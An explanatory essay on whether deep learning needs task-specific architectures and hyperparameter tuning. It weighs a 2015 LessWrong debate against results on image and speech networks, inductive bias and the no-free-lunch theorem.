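# Hyperparameter tuning, task-specific architecture, and whether one neural network can serve many tasks

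## The argument that every task needs its own tuned network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another and learns most of its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that builds such networks out of many layers. By 2015 it was the leading method for both recognising objects in photographs and transcribing speech, but engineers used different networks for the two jobs, and specialists designed and adjusted each one. General intelligence is the ability to learn the whole range of intellectual tasks that a person can learn. Some people argued that if every new task needs a new network and an expert to tune it, deep learning by itself will not amount to general intelligence, because the experts are doing part of the work.

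### How a network learns

A computer stores a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, as a list of 784 brightness values. A network passes that list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input x by a table of numbers W, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple nonlinear function f, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The layer's output is f(Wx + b), where b holds the constants. Without f, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer. The last layer outputs ten numbers, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and the network's answer is the digit with the largest number.

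The entries of W and b are the network's parameters, or more loosely its weights. They start out random, and the first answers are worthless. Training improves them by means of a loss, a formula that compares the network's output with the right answer and gives a larger number the further apart the two lie. A plain count of wrong answers might seem the more natural yardstick, but nudging one weight by a hair usually changes no answer at all, so the count gives no clue which way to nudge. The loss changes smoothly. Calculus therefore supplies its slope with respect to every weight, and gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight a little way downhill:

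new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The number η (the Greek letter eta) is the learning rate, which sets the step size. In practice, the computer works out the slopes from a small batch of examples, takes a step, and moves to the next batch.

A network with enough weights can fit its training examples closely and still fail on new ones, so engineers keep some examples out of training. They adjust the weights on the training data, compare settings on separate validation data, and report the final score on test data used for neither.

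Those "rival settings" are the hyperparameters, which someone fixes outside the training of the weights. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), a grant-maker's notes on its talks with three machine learning researchers, describes a hyperparameter as "set in advance of optimizing the parameters in a model". Its examples include the learning rate, the choice of loss, the number of training steps, the number of layers, and the number of neurons in each layer (each neuron produces one entry of the layer's output).

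A small network from a textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *How to choose a neural network's hyper-parameters?*, illustrates the division. It reads the digit pictures through one middle layer of 30 neurons. The table leading into that layer has 784 × 30 = 23,520 entries, the table leading out has 30 × 10 = 300, and there are 40 constants, for a total of 23,860 weights. Training sets these weights, but a person picks the number of middle-layer neurons, the batch size (10 pictures), the number of passes through the training data (30), the learning rate η, and a number λ that sets how heavily the loss penalises large weights. Even the 10 outputs are a choice, since four yes-or-no outputs would be enough to label ten digits (2⁴ = 16), and only a trial shows that ten work better.

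A few badly chosen settings can keep a network with 23,860 weights from learning. With η = 10 and λ = 1,000, the textbook's network classified 1,030 of 10,000 validation digits correctly after one pass through the data and 967 after thirty, about the same as random guessing. Those scores don't show which setting is at fault. The chapter then tries a simpler network with no middle layer, 1,000 training images and a smaller λ. Lowering η from 10 to 1 in that network raised the score after the first pass from 12 out of 100 to 62.

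A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. Architectural choices are hyperparameters in the broad sense, but they deserve their own name because they can encode knowledge about the data. Open Philanthropy's notes give the example of a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of its input. An engineer who chooses it for pictures assumes that cat fur looks the same in one corner as in another. The notes also describe small changes to architecture as "more of an art than a science". Choosing them is hard partly because many hyperparameters change only in whole steps (a network can have four layers or five, but nothing in between), so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

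A task is a mapping to be learned together with a measure of success. In speech transcription, for example, the mapping is from a recording to its transcript, and success means getting as few words wrong as possible. A modality is a kind of data, such as images, sound or text. Recognising objects in photographs and transcribing speech differ in both task and modality, whereas two video games that a program plays from the screen differ only in task.

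### The exchange on LessWrong

Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) appeared on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and the future of AI. Most of the essay is about brains. Cannell argued that they consist mainly of general learning machinery, not specialised circuits laid down by evolution, and cited evidence such as an experiment in which the hearing region of rewired ferrets came to process sight. He also cited deep learning systems, which dominated the main benchmarks in vision, speech recognition and various language tasks, and had now reached Atari video games, all by running simple learning algorithms such as gradient descent on fast hardware. Cannell took this as proof that simple architectures combined with general learning are a path to general intelligence, and "perhaps the only viable path".

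He wrote that any practical learning system needs some prior knowledge to narrow its search, and that in deep learning this knowledge takes the form of "a compact, small set of hyperparameters", which control the learning and specify the architecture. He took the field's recent success to suggest that the ideal amount is "just a little". Data supplies the rest, so the same learner becomes a visual system if it trains on images, a speech recogniser if it trains on speech, and a game player if it trains on Atari games.

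Vast.ai, the company Cannell founded and runs, dates the essay to 24 June 2015 in an anniversary notice, *A Decade Later* (2025), and says that ten years of progress have validated the idea. The company is not an independent judge of its founder's work, but its notice states the position in its boldest form, that learning, rather than structure engineers design in advance, is the key to intelligent systems.

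About a month later, a commenter who had read Cannell's essay replied to him in another LessWrong thread, where members were collecting the best arguments against worrying about AI. Cannell had also posted his view of the brain there. The commenter wrote that he was misrepresenting what deep learning's success showed, because modern systems were "absolutely fine-tuned to the task at hand". The commenter quoted Cannell as allowing them only "a small number of hyperparameters", which is close to his meaning but not his exact wording, and objected that leading networks had quite a few, and more for harder tasks. The commenter added that only a small number of researchers could tune them well enough to match the best results, and that nobody used the same network on images and audio because it "wouldn't work very well".

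The commenter also pointed to tasks that deep learning could not yet do at all, such as storing long-term memories of a complicated situation that the system sees only in part, or higher cognitive skills that no one knew how to approach. The commenter argued that solving these would take new hard-wired architectures with knowledge of the problem built in, rather than larger networks. Another example was Watson, the IBM question-answering system that combined many separate programs and had beaten the human champions of *Jeopardy!*. The commenter thought a single deep network with the same computing resources would do worse.

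The same commenter granted that deep learning was a very powerful technique and would "probably have a role to play" in any artificial general intelligence, but complained that Cannell had mistaken this part for the whole.

Cannell answered by citing DeepMind's Atari agent, which was entirely a neural network and which he called the most successful early precursor of general intelligence. The commenter replied that this agent had no memory, and that DeepMind's own remedy, the neural Turing machine, was a hybrid because it joined a network to something like a database. Cannell still considered it a neural network because a general learning algorithm trained all of it. He did concede that deep learning as of 2015 was no "grail" and that architectures had substantial room for improvement. The commenter responded that many of those improvements would depend on the task. Building three-dimensional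 geometry into a network should help it see but would not help it understand language, so past a certain point engineers would be improving vision networks or language networks rather than neural networks in general.

A critical commenter on Cannell's essay wrote that deep learning had so many variants and hyperparameters to adapt to each task that optimising them was "a non-trivial learning problem on its own".

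### The argument in premises

The commenter never set the case out step by step. The following reconstruction is ours.

- **P1.** The best networks have architectures shaped to their task.
- **P2.** Choosing their hyperparameters takes scarce human skill, afresh for each task.
- **P3.** One network made to do several such tasks does worse than separate networks.
- **P4.** What people must supply for each task is something the learning method lacks.
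- **C.** So deep learning alone will not reach general intelligence.

Either P1 or P2 could be true without the other, though they are easy to confuse because architecture is itself a matter of hyperparameters. If every modality had its own ideal architecture, but a beginner could look up the right one in a table, P1 would be true and P2 false. If one architecture suited everything, but only a few experts could find a learning rate at which it trained properly, and they had to search for a new one each time, P2 would be true and P1 false.

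Nobody in the exchange stated P4 outright, but the argument needs it. The other three premises describe how engineers worked in 2015 and how well the results performed, while the conclusion is about what a method can ever achieve. The conclusion follows only if the experts contributed something the method could not come up with by itself. The commenter came closest to saying so when predicting that hard-wired architectures would solve the open problems by "knowing things about it in advance". Someone who accepts P1 to P3 can still reject P4, since a network might pick up the same knowledge from more data, or a second program might do the tuning. If tuning is a learning problem, a learning machine might be able to do it, but whether one can is an empirical question.

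The argument also depends on how much worse the single network is. P1 is about the best networks, but a general intelligence need not be the best at any task. Most people who can read, drive and cook are not champions at any of the three. If one network does several tasks slightly less well than a set of specialists would, it is "worse" and P3 is true, but P3 gives C almost no support. The commenter's phrase about images and audio suggests a much larger gap.

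The meaning of "alone" in the conclusion, C, also depends on what counts as deep learning. Cannell and the commenter agreed about what the neural Turing machine did but disagreed about whether it was pure deep learning. Cannell counted a network with an attached memory as deep learning as long as a general algorithm trained it, which makes C a strong claim. The commenter considered any system with a specialised component a hybrid, which makes C close to a truism that Cannell himself might have accepted.

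### Four meanings of "the same network"

The phrase "one network" in P3 is also ambiguous. Suppose a nature reserve wants to identify birds from photographs and from recordings of their song. If its engineers say they use the same network for both jobs, they could mean any of four things.

People who say one network can serve many tasks might mean that the same learning method works for all of them. Gradient descent trains both the photograph network and the song network, but the two have very different layouts and share little besides the training method.

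They might mean the same architecture. The engineers turn each recording into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment, and scale it to the dimensions of a photograph so that one architecture can take either. They train one copy on photographs with a learning rate of 0.1. The copy trained on songs learns nothing at that rate, so they lower its rate to 0.01.

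They might mean the same architecture and hyperparameters. In that case, the copy trained on songs must use 0.1 and every other setting that suited the photographs. Only the data and the resulting weights differ.

Or they might mean the same weights, in which case the reserve keeps one file of trained numbers and uses it to identify the bird from either a photograph or a recording.

Each of these requires more sharing than the one before, and P3 means something different in each case. If the two tasks share only the learning method, P3 means that some other approach beats deep learning on at least one of them. The remark about Watson applies to this version of P3, but the remark about images and audio does not. If the tasks also share an architecture, P3 means that a common layout reduces accuracy even when experts tune each copy separately, which adds little to P1. If they share hyperparameters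 too, the lost accuracy includes whatever separate tuning would have gained, so P3 overlaps with P2.

When two tasks share weights, training must lower the sum of the photograph and song losses, and each step follows the sum of their slopes. Where the slopes point in opposite directions, a step that improves the naming of songs undoes some progress on photographs. This loss of performance on one task from training the same weights on another is called interference. Even severe interference would not show that the reserve needs more experts, because the reserve could train two copies of one design with the same settings, which takes more computing and storage but no further skill. Evidence that tasks interfere therefore supports P3 in the sense of shared weights, but does not support P1 or P2.

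Open Philanthropy's notes report that DeepMind achieved human-level play on a wide variety of Atari games "using a single architecture". This shows that one design can work for many games, but it does not by itself show that one set of weights can play them all. The games also involved only one modality, since the network received each of them through the screen.

The commenter most likely meant a shared architecture, because the sentence after the one about images and audio is about tuning the architecture to the task, but the words "the same network" fit shared weights at least as well. Whether the two sides disagree depends on which the commenter meant. An engineer would train Cannell's learner once on images to get a visual system, and again from scratch on speech to get a speech recogniser, so its weights never have to serve both. If the commenter meant only that one set of weights would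 do badly at the two jobs, Cannell could have agreed without changing his position.

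## Why images and sound were given different networks

The LessWrong commenter described the practice of 2015 correctly. Engineers recognised objects with convolutional networks and transcribed speech with systems that had extra components for tracking a signal over time. The systems differed partly because images and sound are different modalities and partly because recognising objects and transcribing speech are different tasks, but the commenter did not separate these reasons. Most of the results below date from 2012 to 2017. Transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017, are now used for much of the work in both fields.

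### Convolution on a photograph

The small digit network had a separate weight for every pairing of an input with an output. Engineers call such layers fully connected, and they become unmanageable with photographs. Take a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the picture holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose the first layer should produce 64 feature maps of the same height and width, where a feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly one pattern is present at each position. The maps hold 224 × 224 × 64 = 3,211,264 numbers. A fully connected layer would need

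150,528 × 3,211,264 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹¹ weights.

At four bytes per weight, the weights of this single layer would take up about 1.9 terabytes of memory. A graphics card of the kind researchers used for image networks in 2012 had 3 gigabytes.

Convolution reduces this number in two ways. First, the layer is local, meaning each output depends only on a small patch of the picture around its own position. Simonyan and Zisserman's *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the VGG network, uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels, the smallest size that has a left, right, top, bottom and centre. Each output then needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights instead of 150,528, and the whole layer needs about 87 million. Second, the layer shares its weights, so all the outputs in one feature map use the same 27. With 64 maps, the layer needs 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights, not counting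 the 64 added constants.

In one dimension, a filter with the two weights −1 and 1 can detect an edge in a row of brightness values such as 0, 0, 5, 5, 5, 5. The filter starts over the first two values, multiplies each value by the weight above it, and adds the products. It then moves one place to the right and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the row. The results are 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, so the filter responds only at the edge between dark and bright. If the edge moves one place to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 and the results become 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, so the response also moves one place to the right.

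Mathematicians call this property translation equivariance and write it as f(shift x) = shift f(x). It follows directly from weight sharing. The output at position i is

yᵢ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢ₊ₖ

and if the input moves s places to the right, every xᵢ₊ₖ becomes xᵢ₊ₖ₋ₛ, which turns the sum into yᵢ₋ₛ. The step works because the weight wₖ is the same at every i. It holds exactly only away from the borders and only for a filter that moves one place at a time. If the filter jumps four pixels at a time, the rule is exact only for shifts by multiples of four.

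Equivariance reduces the number of training examples a network needs, because filters learned from cats on the left of the picture also work for cats on the right. Most image networks of the time also had pooling layers, which keep only the largest response within each small neighbourhood, so a shift of a pixel or two hardly changes the input to later layers.

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, presented the network now called AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. In that year's ImageNet contest, a system that averaged the predictions of seven such networks failed to include the right category in its five guesses for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Krizhevsky and colleagues used convolution because, they argued, even a dataset as large as ImageNet cannot fully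 specify so complex a task, so the model also needs built-in prior knowledge. Convolution supplies "strong and mostly correct assumptions about the nature of images", namely that nearby pixels depend on each other and that the same statistics hold across the whole picture.

"ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" also said that a convolutional network's best theoretical performance was probably slightly worse than that of an unrestricted network with layers of similar size. This bears on P4, the premise that experts supply something the learning method lacks. If the paper is right, the engineer's knowledge makes training practical, but a network without it could in principle have learned the same thing from more data on bigger machines. In 2012 nobody could test this at the scale photographs required.

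### From a waveform to a spectrogram

A microphone turns sound into a single sequence of numbers, the air pressure at successive instants. At 16,000 samples a second, ten seconds of speech give 160,000 numbers. One sample carries little information, and a meaningful unit such as a word can span thousands of them.

Most engineers therefore convert the waveform into a spectrogram before giving it to a network. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. A program cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, typically 10 to 30 milliseconds long, and fades each frame out towards its ends so that the cuts do not create spurious frequencies. A Fourier transform then measures how strongly each frequency is present in each frame, and the results, placed side by side, form the spectrogram. If a new 25-millisecond frame starts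 every 10 milliseconds, each frame holds 400 samples and ten seconds yield about 1,000 frames. Grouping the frequencies in each frame into 80 bands leaves about 80,000 numbers, half as many as in the waveform.

The bands usually follow the mel scale, which imitates human hearing:

mel = 2595 × log₁₀(1 + frequency in hertz ÷ 700)

The interval from 100 to 200 hertz covers about 133 mels, while the interval from 7,000 to 7,100 hertz covers only about 15. Evenly spaced mel bands therefore span fewer hertz at low frequencies, where listeners hear fine differences, than at high frequencies. The table normally keeps only the strength of each frequency and drops its phase, the point the wave has reached in its cycle.

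All this happens in the front end, the part of a system that turns raw data into the network's input. The front end has its own hyperparameters, such as frame length. A longer frame separates neighbouring frequencies better but makes it harder to tell when a sound begins. McLoughlin and colleagues find that different settings suit different tasks, which gives P1 and P2 some support even before anyone has chosen a network.

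### Where the resemblance to a photograph ends

A spectrogram can be printed as a picture, and people have read spectrograms that way since the 1940s. An image network can also take one as input, but convolution with small square filters builds in assumptions about both axes, and those assumptions are doubtful along the frequency axis.

Both axes of a photograph measure distance across the scene, while a spectrogram has one axis for time and one for frequency. Moving a pattern along the time axis only changes when the sound occurs, but moving it far along the frequency axis can turn it into a different sound. Enlarging a cat in a photograph makes it look closer, whereas enlarging a pattern in a spectrogram makes the sound last longer and spread over more frequencies. McLoughlin and colleagues give the example of texture, where two matching patches in the corners of a photograph may both be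 grass, but matching patches at 0–50 hertz and 16–18 kilohertz in a spectrogram are probably unrelated.

Harmonics make it harder to share weights along the frequency axis. A string that vibrates 200 times a second also produces energy at 400, 600 and 800 hertz. If the note rises to 220 hertz, these move to 440, 660 and 880, so the lowest line climbs by 20 hertz and the fourth by 80. The pattern stretches as it rises, and sharing weights does not allow for stretching. On a logarithmic axis, a change of pitch f moves every harmonic by the same distance, because log(k × f) = log k + log f, but the harmonics are still far apart. *Generative Extraction of Audio Classifiers for Speaker Identification* (2022) points out that two frequencies a factor of two apart often come from one source, and a filter three bands high will not cover both.

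Wyse (2017), in *Audio spectrogram representations for processing with Convolutional Neural Networks*, also describes sounds as "transparent". When two people talk at once, their sound waves add, so one cell of the spectrogram can hold energy from both. In a photograph, a pixel nearly always belongs to one object, because the nearer object hides the one behind it.

Wyse also tested this by using a version of VGG trained on photographs to impose the texture of one sound on the content of another. This technique works strikingly well with pictures, but the results with spectrograms were far less compelling. A network that was trained on 2,000 short sound clips and treated each frequency as a separate channel (like red, green and blue in an image), rather than as a position, did not add the audible flaws that the image network did. Because the two networks differed in both training data and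 layout, the comparison does not show whether the architecture or the borrowed weights caused the flaws. The test also involved generating sounds, and flaws that a listener notices might not affect a network that only classifies sounds.

These differences may matter less than they seem to when the task is naming sounds. The tutorial *Music Classification* (2021) reports that networks designed to take harmonics into account performed about as well as ordinary convolutional ones. A network built on a wrong assumption about the data can still perform nearly as well if its later layers can compensate.

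### Getting from sound to text

Speech recognisers also had to turn a recording of a sentence into a string of words whose length was not known in advance, whereas a photograph needed only one label. The training data included the words spoken in each recording, but usually not when each one was spoken.

For decades engineers solved this with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that treats speech as a sequence of states, each standing for part of a speech sound. The model includes the probability of moving from each state to the next and the probability that each state produces a given frame of sound. A search then finds the sequence of states that best accounts for the recording, which gives the order and timing of the sounds. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, researchers began in 2012–2013 to use deep networks for the acoustic model, the part that relates a snippet of audio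 to a speech sound, and kept the hidden Markov model for the transitions. The network estimates the probability of each state given the sound, but the search uses the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's estimate by the overall frequency of the state gives this second probability, up to a factor that is the same for every state.

Abdel-Hamid, Mohamed and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Speech Recognition*, added convolution to this hybrid, adapting an image design to speech. They moved their filters along the frequency axis only and left the hidden Markov model to handle time. Speakers with longer or shorter vocal tracts produce the same vowel at slightly different frequencies, so a recogniser needs to tolerate small shifts, but not large ones, since low and high frequencies contain different patterns. In standard weight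 sharing, a filter keeps the same weights across the whole spectrum. They tried limited weight sharing instead, in which only neighbouring positions that feed the same pooling output share weights, so each region of the spectrum learns its own filters.

On TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences, the network with limited sharing made over 8% fewer errors in identifying speech sounds than a fully connected network. The standard scheme did almost as well. On a voice search task with 18 hours of speech, the network with limited sharing made about 8% fewer word errors than a fully connected one, or 6% fewer when both networks had a preliminary round of training. Most of the gain on TIMIT therefore came from convolution itself, which works in much the same way on photographs. Adapting it to speech added a little accuracy and made the model smaller. With limited sharing, however, neighbouring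 regions no longer produce comparable outputs, so engineers cannot stack another convolutional layer on top.

Few speech researchers ran filters along the time axis in those years. Mitra and Franco (2015) remark in *Time-frequency convolutional networks for robust speech recognition* that the idea had met with little enthusiasm.

The other answer was to drop the hidden Markov model and let a network handle time by itself. A recurrent layer takes the frames in order and combines each one with its own previous output:

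hₜ = f(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the input at time t, hₜ is the layer's output, and the weights W and U are the same at every step. Information from early frames can influence later outputs. In a bidirectional version, a second pass runs from the end of the recording to the beginning, and the layer adds the two results.

That still leaves the question of timing, which connectionist temporal classification (CTC) settles with a special loss. At every time step the network gives a probability to each letter and to a blank symbol that stands for no letter. To turn a string of such symbols into text, the program merges repeats and then deletes the blanks. With three time steps and "–" for the blank, the word "no" can come from nno, noo, –no, n–o or no–. The probability of "no" is the sum over these five strings, and the probability of each string is the product of its three symbols' probabilities.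 The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum. Training thus raises the probability of the right text without anyone having to mark where each letter falls. (A double letter, as in "hello", needs a blank between the two l's, or they would merge.)

### WaveNet and the raw waveform

van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, skipped the spectrogram and worked on the waveform itself. Their network generates sound one sample at a time, each time estimating the probabilities of 256 possible values for the next sample from the samples before it.

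The obstacle is distance. If every layer combines two adjacent values, each added layer extends the network's reach by one sample, and covering 1,024 samples takes 1,023 layers. WaveNet uses dilated filters, which skip over values. The first layer combines neighbours, the second combines values two places apart, the third four, and so on up to 512. Ten layers then reach

1 + (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1,024 samples,

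or 64 milliseconds at 16,000 samples a second. Repeating the block extends the reach further, and the version that read text aloud covered 240 milliseconds.

In listening tests, people rated the naturalness of WaveNet's American English at 4.21 out of 5, against 3.86 for the better of two older systems and 4.55 for recordings of a real speaker. But the span of earlier audio WaveNet used was still too short to capture the intonation of a sentence. When it was given only the text, it sometimes stressed the wrong words. Van den Oord and colleagues fixed this by adding pitch values from a separate model that worked on a coarser timescale.

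WaveNet's dilations were designed for sound, but its inventors based the network on PixelCNN, which generates pictures pixel by pixel. They kept PixelCNN's nonlinear function, which in their first experiments worked much better on audio than the usual one of replacing negative numbers with zero. They also applied the architecture to music and, with a few layers added, to recognising speech sounds on TIMIT, where its error rate of 18.8% was the best they knew of for a network trained on raw audio.

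### AlexNet and Deep Speech 2, part by part

*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, a good counterpart to AlexNet. Dario Amodei was also one of the three researchers in Open Philanthropy's notes.

| Part | AlexNet (2012) | Deep Speech 2, English (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixels of a 224 × 224 colour photograph | Spectrogram of an utterance of any length |
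| Layers | 5 convolutional, 3 fully connected | 3 convolutional, 7 recurrent, 1 fully connected |
| Weights | 60 million | 100 million |
| Output | One set of probabilities for 1,000 categories | Probabilities for letters, letter pairs and a blank at each time step |
| Loss | Negative log-probability of the right category | CTC |
| After the network | Average over ten croppings of the picture | Search for the best text with the help of a language model |
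| Training data | 1.2 million labelled photographs | 11,940 hours of transcribed speech |
| Artificial variety | Shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies | Noise added to 40% of utterances |
| Batch size | 128 photographs | 512 utterances |
| Learning rate | 0.01, lowered three times by hand | Chosen between 0.0001 and 0.0006, divided by 1.2 after each pass |

VGG and Deep Speech 2 have a good deal in common. Both are trained by gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Both replace negative numbers with zero, although Deep Speech 2 also caps the result at 20. Both begin with convolutional layers. When Amodei and colleagues replaced one layer of filters along time with three layers of filters along time and frequency, Deep Speech 2's word error rate fell from 19.36% to 14.74% on noisy recordings and from 9.52% to 8.61% on ordinary ones. These filters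 shared their weights across the whole spectrum, as image filters do across a picture, but those in the first layer spanned 41 frequency bins, compared with three pixels for VGG's.

Some of the differences come from the modality. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but speech played backwards is no longer speech. The recurrent layers, the CTC loss and the search for the best text come from the task, because their purpose is to produce a string of unknown length. So does the language model, which counts how often words follow one another in a large body of text. It uses no audio, yet it lowered the word error rate from 14.93% to 9.52% in a smaller version of the system. A network that copies out the handwriting in a photograph would need similar parts, while one that only detects whether a recording contains a dog could leave them out.

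Deep Speech 2 also weakens P1 within speech. Older recognisers needed a hand-made pronunciation model for each language. Amodei and colleagues trained the same design on Mandarin and needed to change the network only to suit the Chinese script, mainly by having it output about 6,000 characters instead of letters. They did not build in anything about tones. On three of four sets of clearly read English, the English system made fewer errors than paid human transcribers. On one set of audiobook recordings, for example, its error rate was 5.33%, against 5.83% for the humans. The humans still did better on speech recorded in noisy places such as buses and cafés, with an error rate of 11.84% against the system's 21.79%.

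### Image networks on video soundtracks

If the task accounts for much of the gap, an image network should do well on sound when the task is to attach labels. Hershey, Chaudhuri and colleagues ran something close to this test at Google in *CNN Architectures for Large-Scale Audio Classification* (2016). They acknowledged that the different meanings of time and frequency might justify an architecture specific to audio, but they used image networks with as few changes as possible.

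The networks were trained on the soundtracks of 70 million YouTube videos, 5.24 million hours in all. Each soundtrack was cut into 0.96-second pieces, and each piece was turned into a spectrogram of 96 frames by 64 mel bands, in effect a small grey picture. The networks learned to predict which of 3,087 labels, such as "Song" or "Trumpet", belonged to the video. The program scored a whole soundtrack by averaging the scores of its pieces.

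The changes were small. VGG got a new final layer and a different method of keeping the numbers inside the network in range. AlexNet's first filter moved in smaller steps because the input was smaller than a photograph. Inception V3 and ResNet-50, two image networks from 2015, needed similar changes. A fully connected network was the baseline.

| Network | AUC | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
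| Fully connected | 0.851 | 0.058 |
| AlexNet | 0.894 | 0.115 |
| VGG | 0.911 | 0.161 |
| Inception V3 | 0.918 | 0.181 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.916 | 0.182 |

AUC is the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen video that has a label above one that lacks it, so random guessing gives 0.5. Mean average precision is higher when the correct videos rank near the top for each label. The precision scores look low because most labels are very rare. All five networks trained for 5 million steps. After 17 million steps, ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 0.926 and a mean average precision of 0.212.

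Every image network beat the baseline by a wide margin. The newer ones also beat AlexNet, so improvements made for photographs also helped with sound. This is evidence against the commenter's prediction that many later improvements would help only one kind of task. Hershey and colleagues infer that the filters detect structures that recur in different parts of a spectrogram, much as they do in a picture.

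The experiment included no network designed for audio, which might have done better still. A program assigned the labels using titles, descriptions and even the pictures, and some labels, such as "Web Page", have no obvious sound. Hershey and colleagues also chose the learning rate separately for each network and trained all the weights afresh on soundtracks, so photographs and sound shared an architecture but not hyperparameters or weights.

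Hershey and colleagues did not transcribe speech either. They averaged the scores of one-second pieces of audio, which discards the order of the pieces. Order doesn't matter for detecting whether a trumpet plays somewhere in a video, but it matters for a transcript, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. They said they had not yet tried recurrent networks because their labels applied to the whole video and did not change over time. By 2016, the claim that nobody could use the same network on images and audio was therefore false for labelling sounds, if "the same network" means the same architecture. The best transcription systems still had parts that no image classifier needed.

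## How much knowledge of the task must be built in

Krizhevsky and colleagues built convolution into AlexNet because they thought 1.2 million photographs were too few to teach a network everything about pictures. Researchers have since trained image networks on as many as 4 billion photographs, enough to test whether data can replace an engineer's knowledge. If it can, the best networks would not need architectures shaped to their task, which would count against P1.

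### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions to others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a learner is shown that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6, and must predict what goes with 4. The rule 2x fits all three examples and gives 8. The rule 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) gives 14. Because both rules fit the examples equally well, a learner that answers 8 must have some inductive bias.

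Architecture is one source of such preferences. A filter with the weights −1 and 1, sliding along a row of four values, does the same thing as a fully connected layer with this table of weights:

| | value 1 | value 2 | value 3 | value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| output 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| output 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

A fully connected layer can learn this table, but it could also learn any other set of twelve numbers. Convolution fixes in advance which entries are zero and which repeat, leaving only two numbers to learn.

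The training data can carry a bias too. Engineers who add mirrored copies of their photographs, a form of data augmentation, supply knowledge about pictures without changing the network's layers. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) measured the effect of augmentation on a nearly plain fully connected network. They trained it on 12 million photographs without augmentation, then trained it further on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories. It classified 69.9% of the test pictures correctly. The same architecture reached 75.4% when trained only on CIFAR-10, with augmentation.

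The training procedure also influences which solution a network learns. Bachmann and colleagues found that larger batches made their fully connected networks more accurate, whereas researchers working with convolutional networks have struggled to keep large batches from reducing accuracy. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider this influence minor compared with that of architecture, since networks still do well on new data when every step uses the whole training set, or even when they are trained without gradients.

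P1 is only about architecture. An engineer who removes convolution and adds mirrored photographs to the training data weakens P1 but still supplies knowledge about pictures, which is the subject of P4.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Every learner needs some bias. David Wolpert proved this in 1996 with a result now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. For yes-or-no questions, he showed that every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right, on average, if all possible ways of labelling the inputs count equally. He and William Macready published a counterpart for search and optimisation in 1997.

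A case with two unseen inputs shows why. Whatever the training data contained, there are four ways to complete the labels:

| True labels | Correct if the learner predicts "yes, yes" | Correct if it predicts "yes, no" |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The other two predictions also average one correct out of two. Each input is labeled "yes" in two of the four rows and "no" in the other two, so any guess is right half the time.

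Wolpert stressed a more general formula in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). A learner's expected accuracy is its average accuracy over all possible labellings, weighted by the probability of each. If "yes, yes" has a probability of 0.7 and the other three rows 0.1 each, the learner that predicts "yes, yes" has an expected accuracy of 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × ½ + 0.1 × 0 = 80%, and the one that predicts "yes, no" has only 50%. If all the rows are equally likely, every learner averages 50% again.

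That assumption has odd consequences. By the theorem, a scientist who always picks the method that did worst on validation data wins as often as one who always picks the method that did best, if wins are weighted by size. Wolpert adds that it is difficult to construct a case in which picking the worst method wins.

The theorem implies that a learner must suit the tasks it is used on. It doesn't imply that each task needs its own learner, though people have often cited it as a reason to tailor one to each problem, which would support P1. One bias could suit both photographs and speech if the two have enough in common, and the theorem doesn't show whether they do.

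### What real tasks have in common

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real-world tasks have a great deal in common, because real data are simple in a sense that random data are not. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. A very short program can output a million zeros, but the shortest program for a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list of results. At most one in about 500,000 random strings has a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than the string. Almost all the tasks that the no-free-lunch theorem averages over therefore have labels that look like coin tosses, which nobody can learn to predict.

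To show that real labels are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress them. The right label takes little space to store if the network gives it a high probability. For sets of small photographs and most of the data tables they tried, the compressed labels and the network together took up less space than the uncompressed labels.

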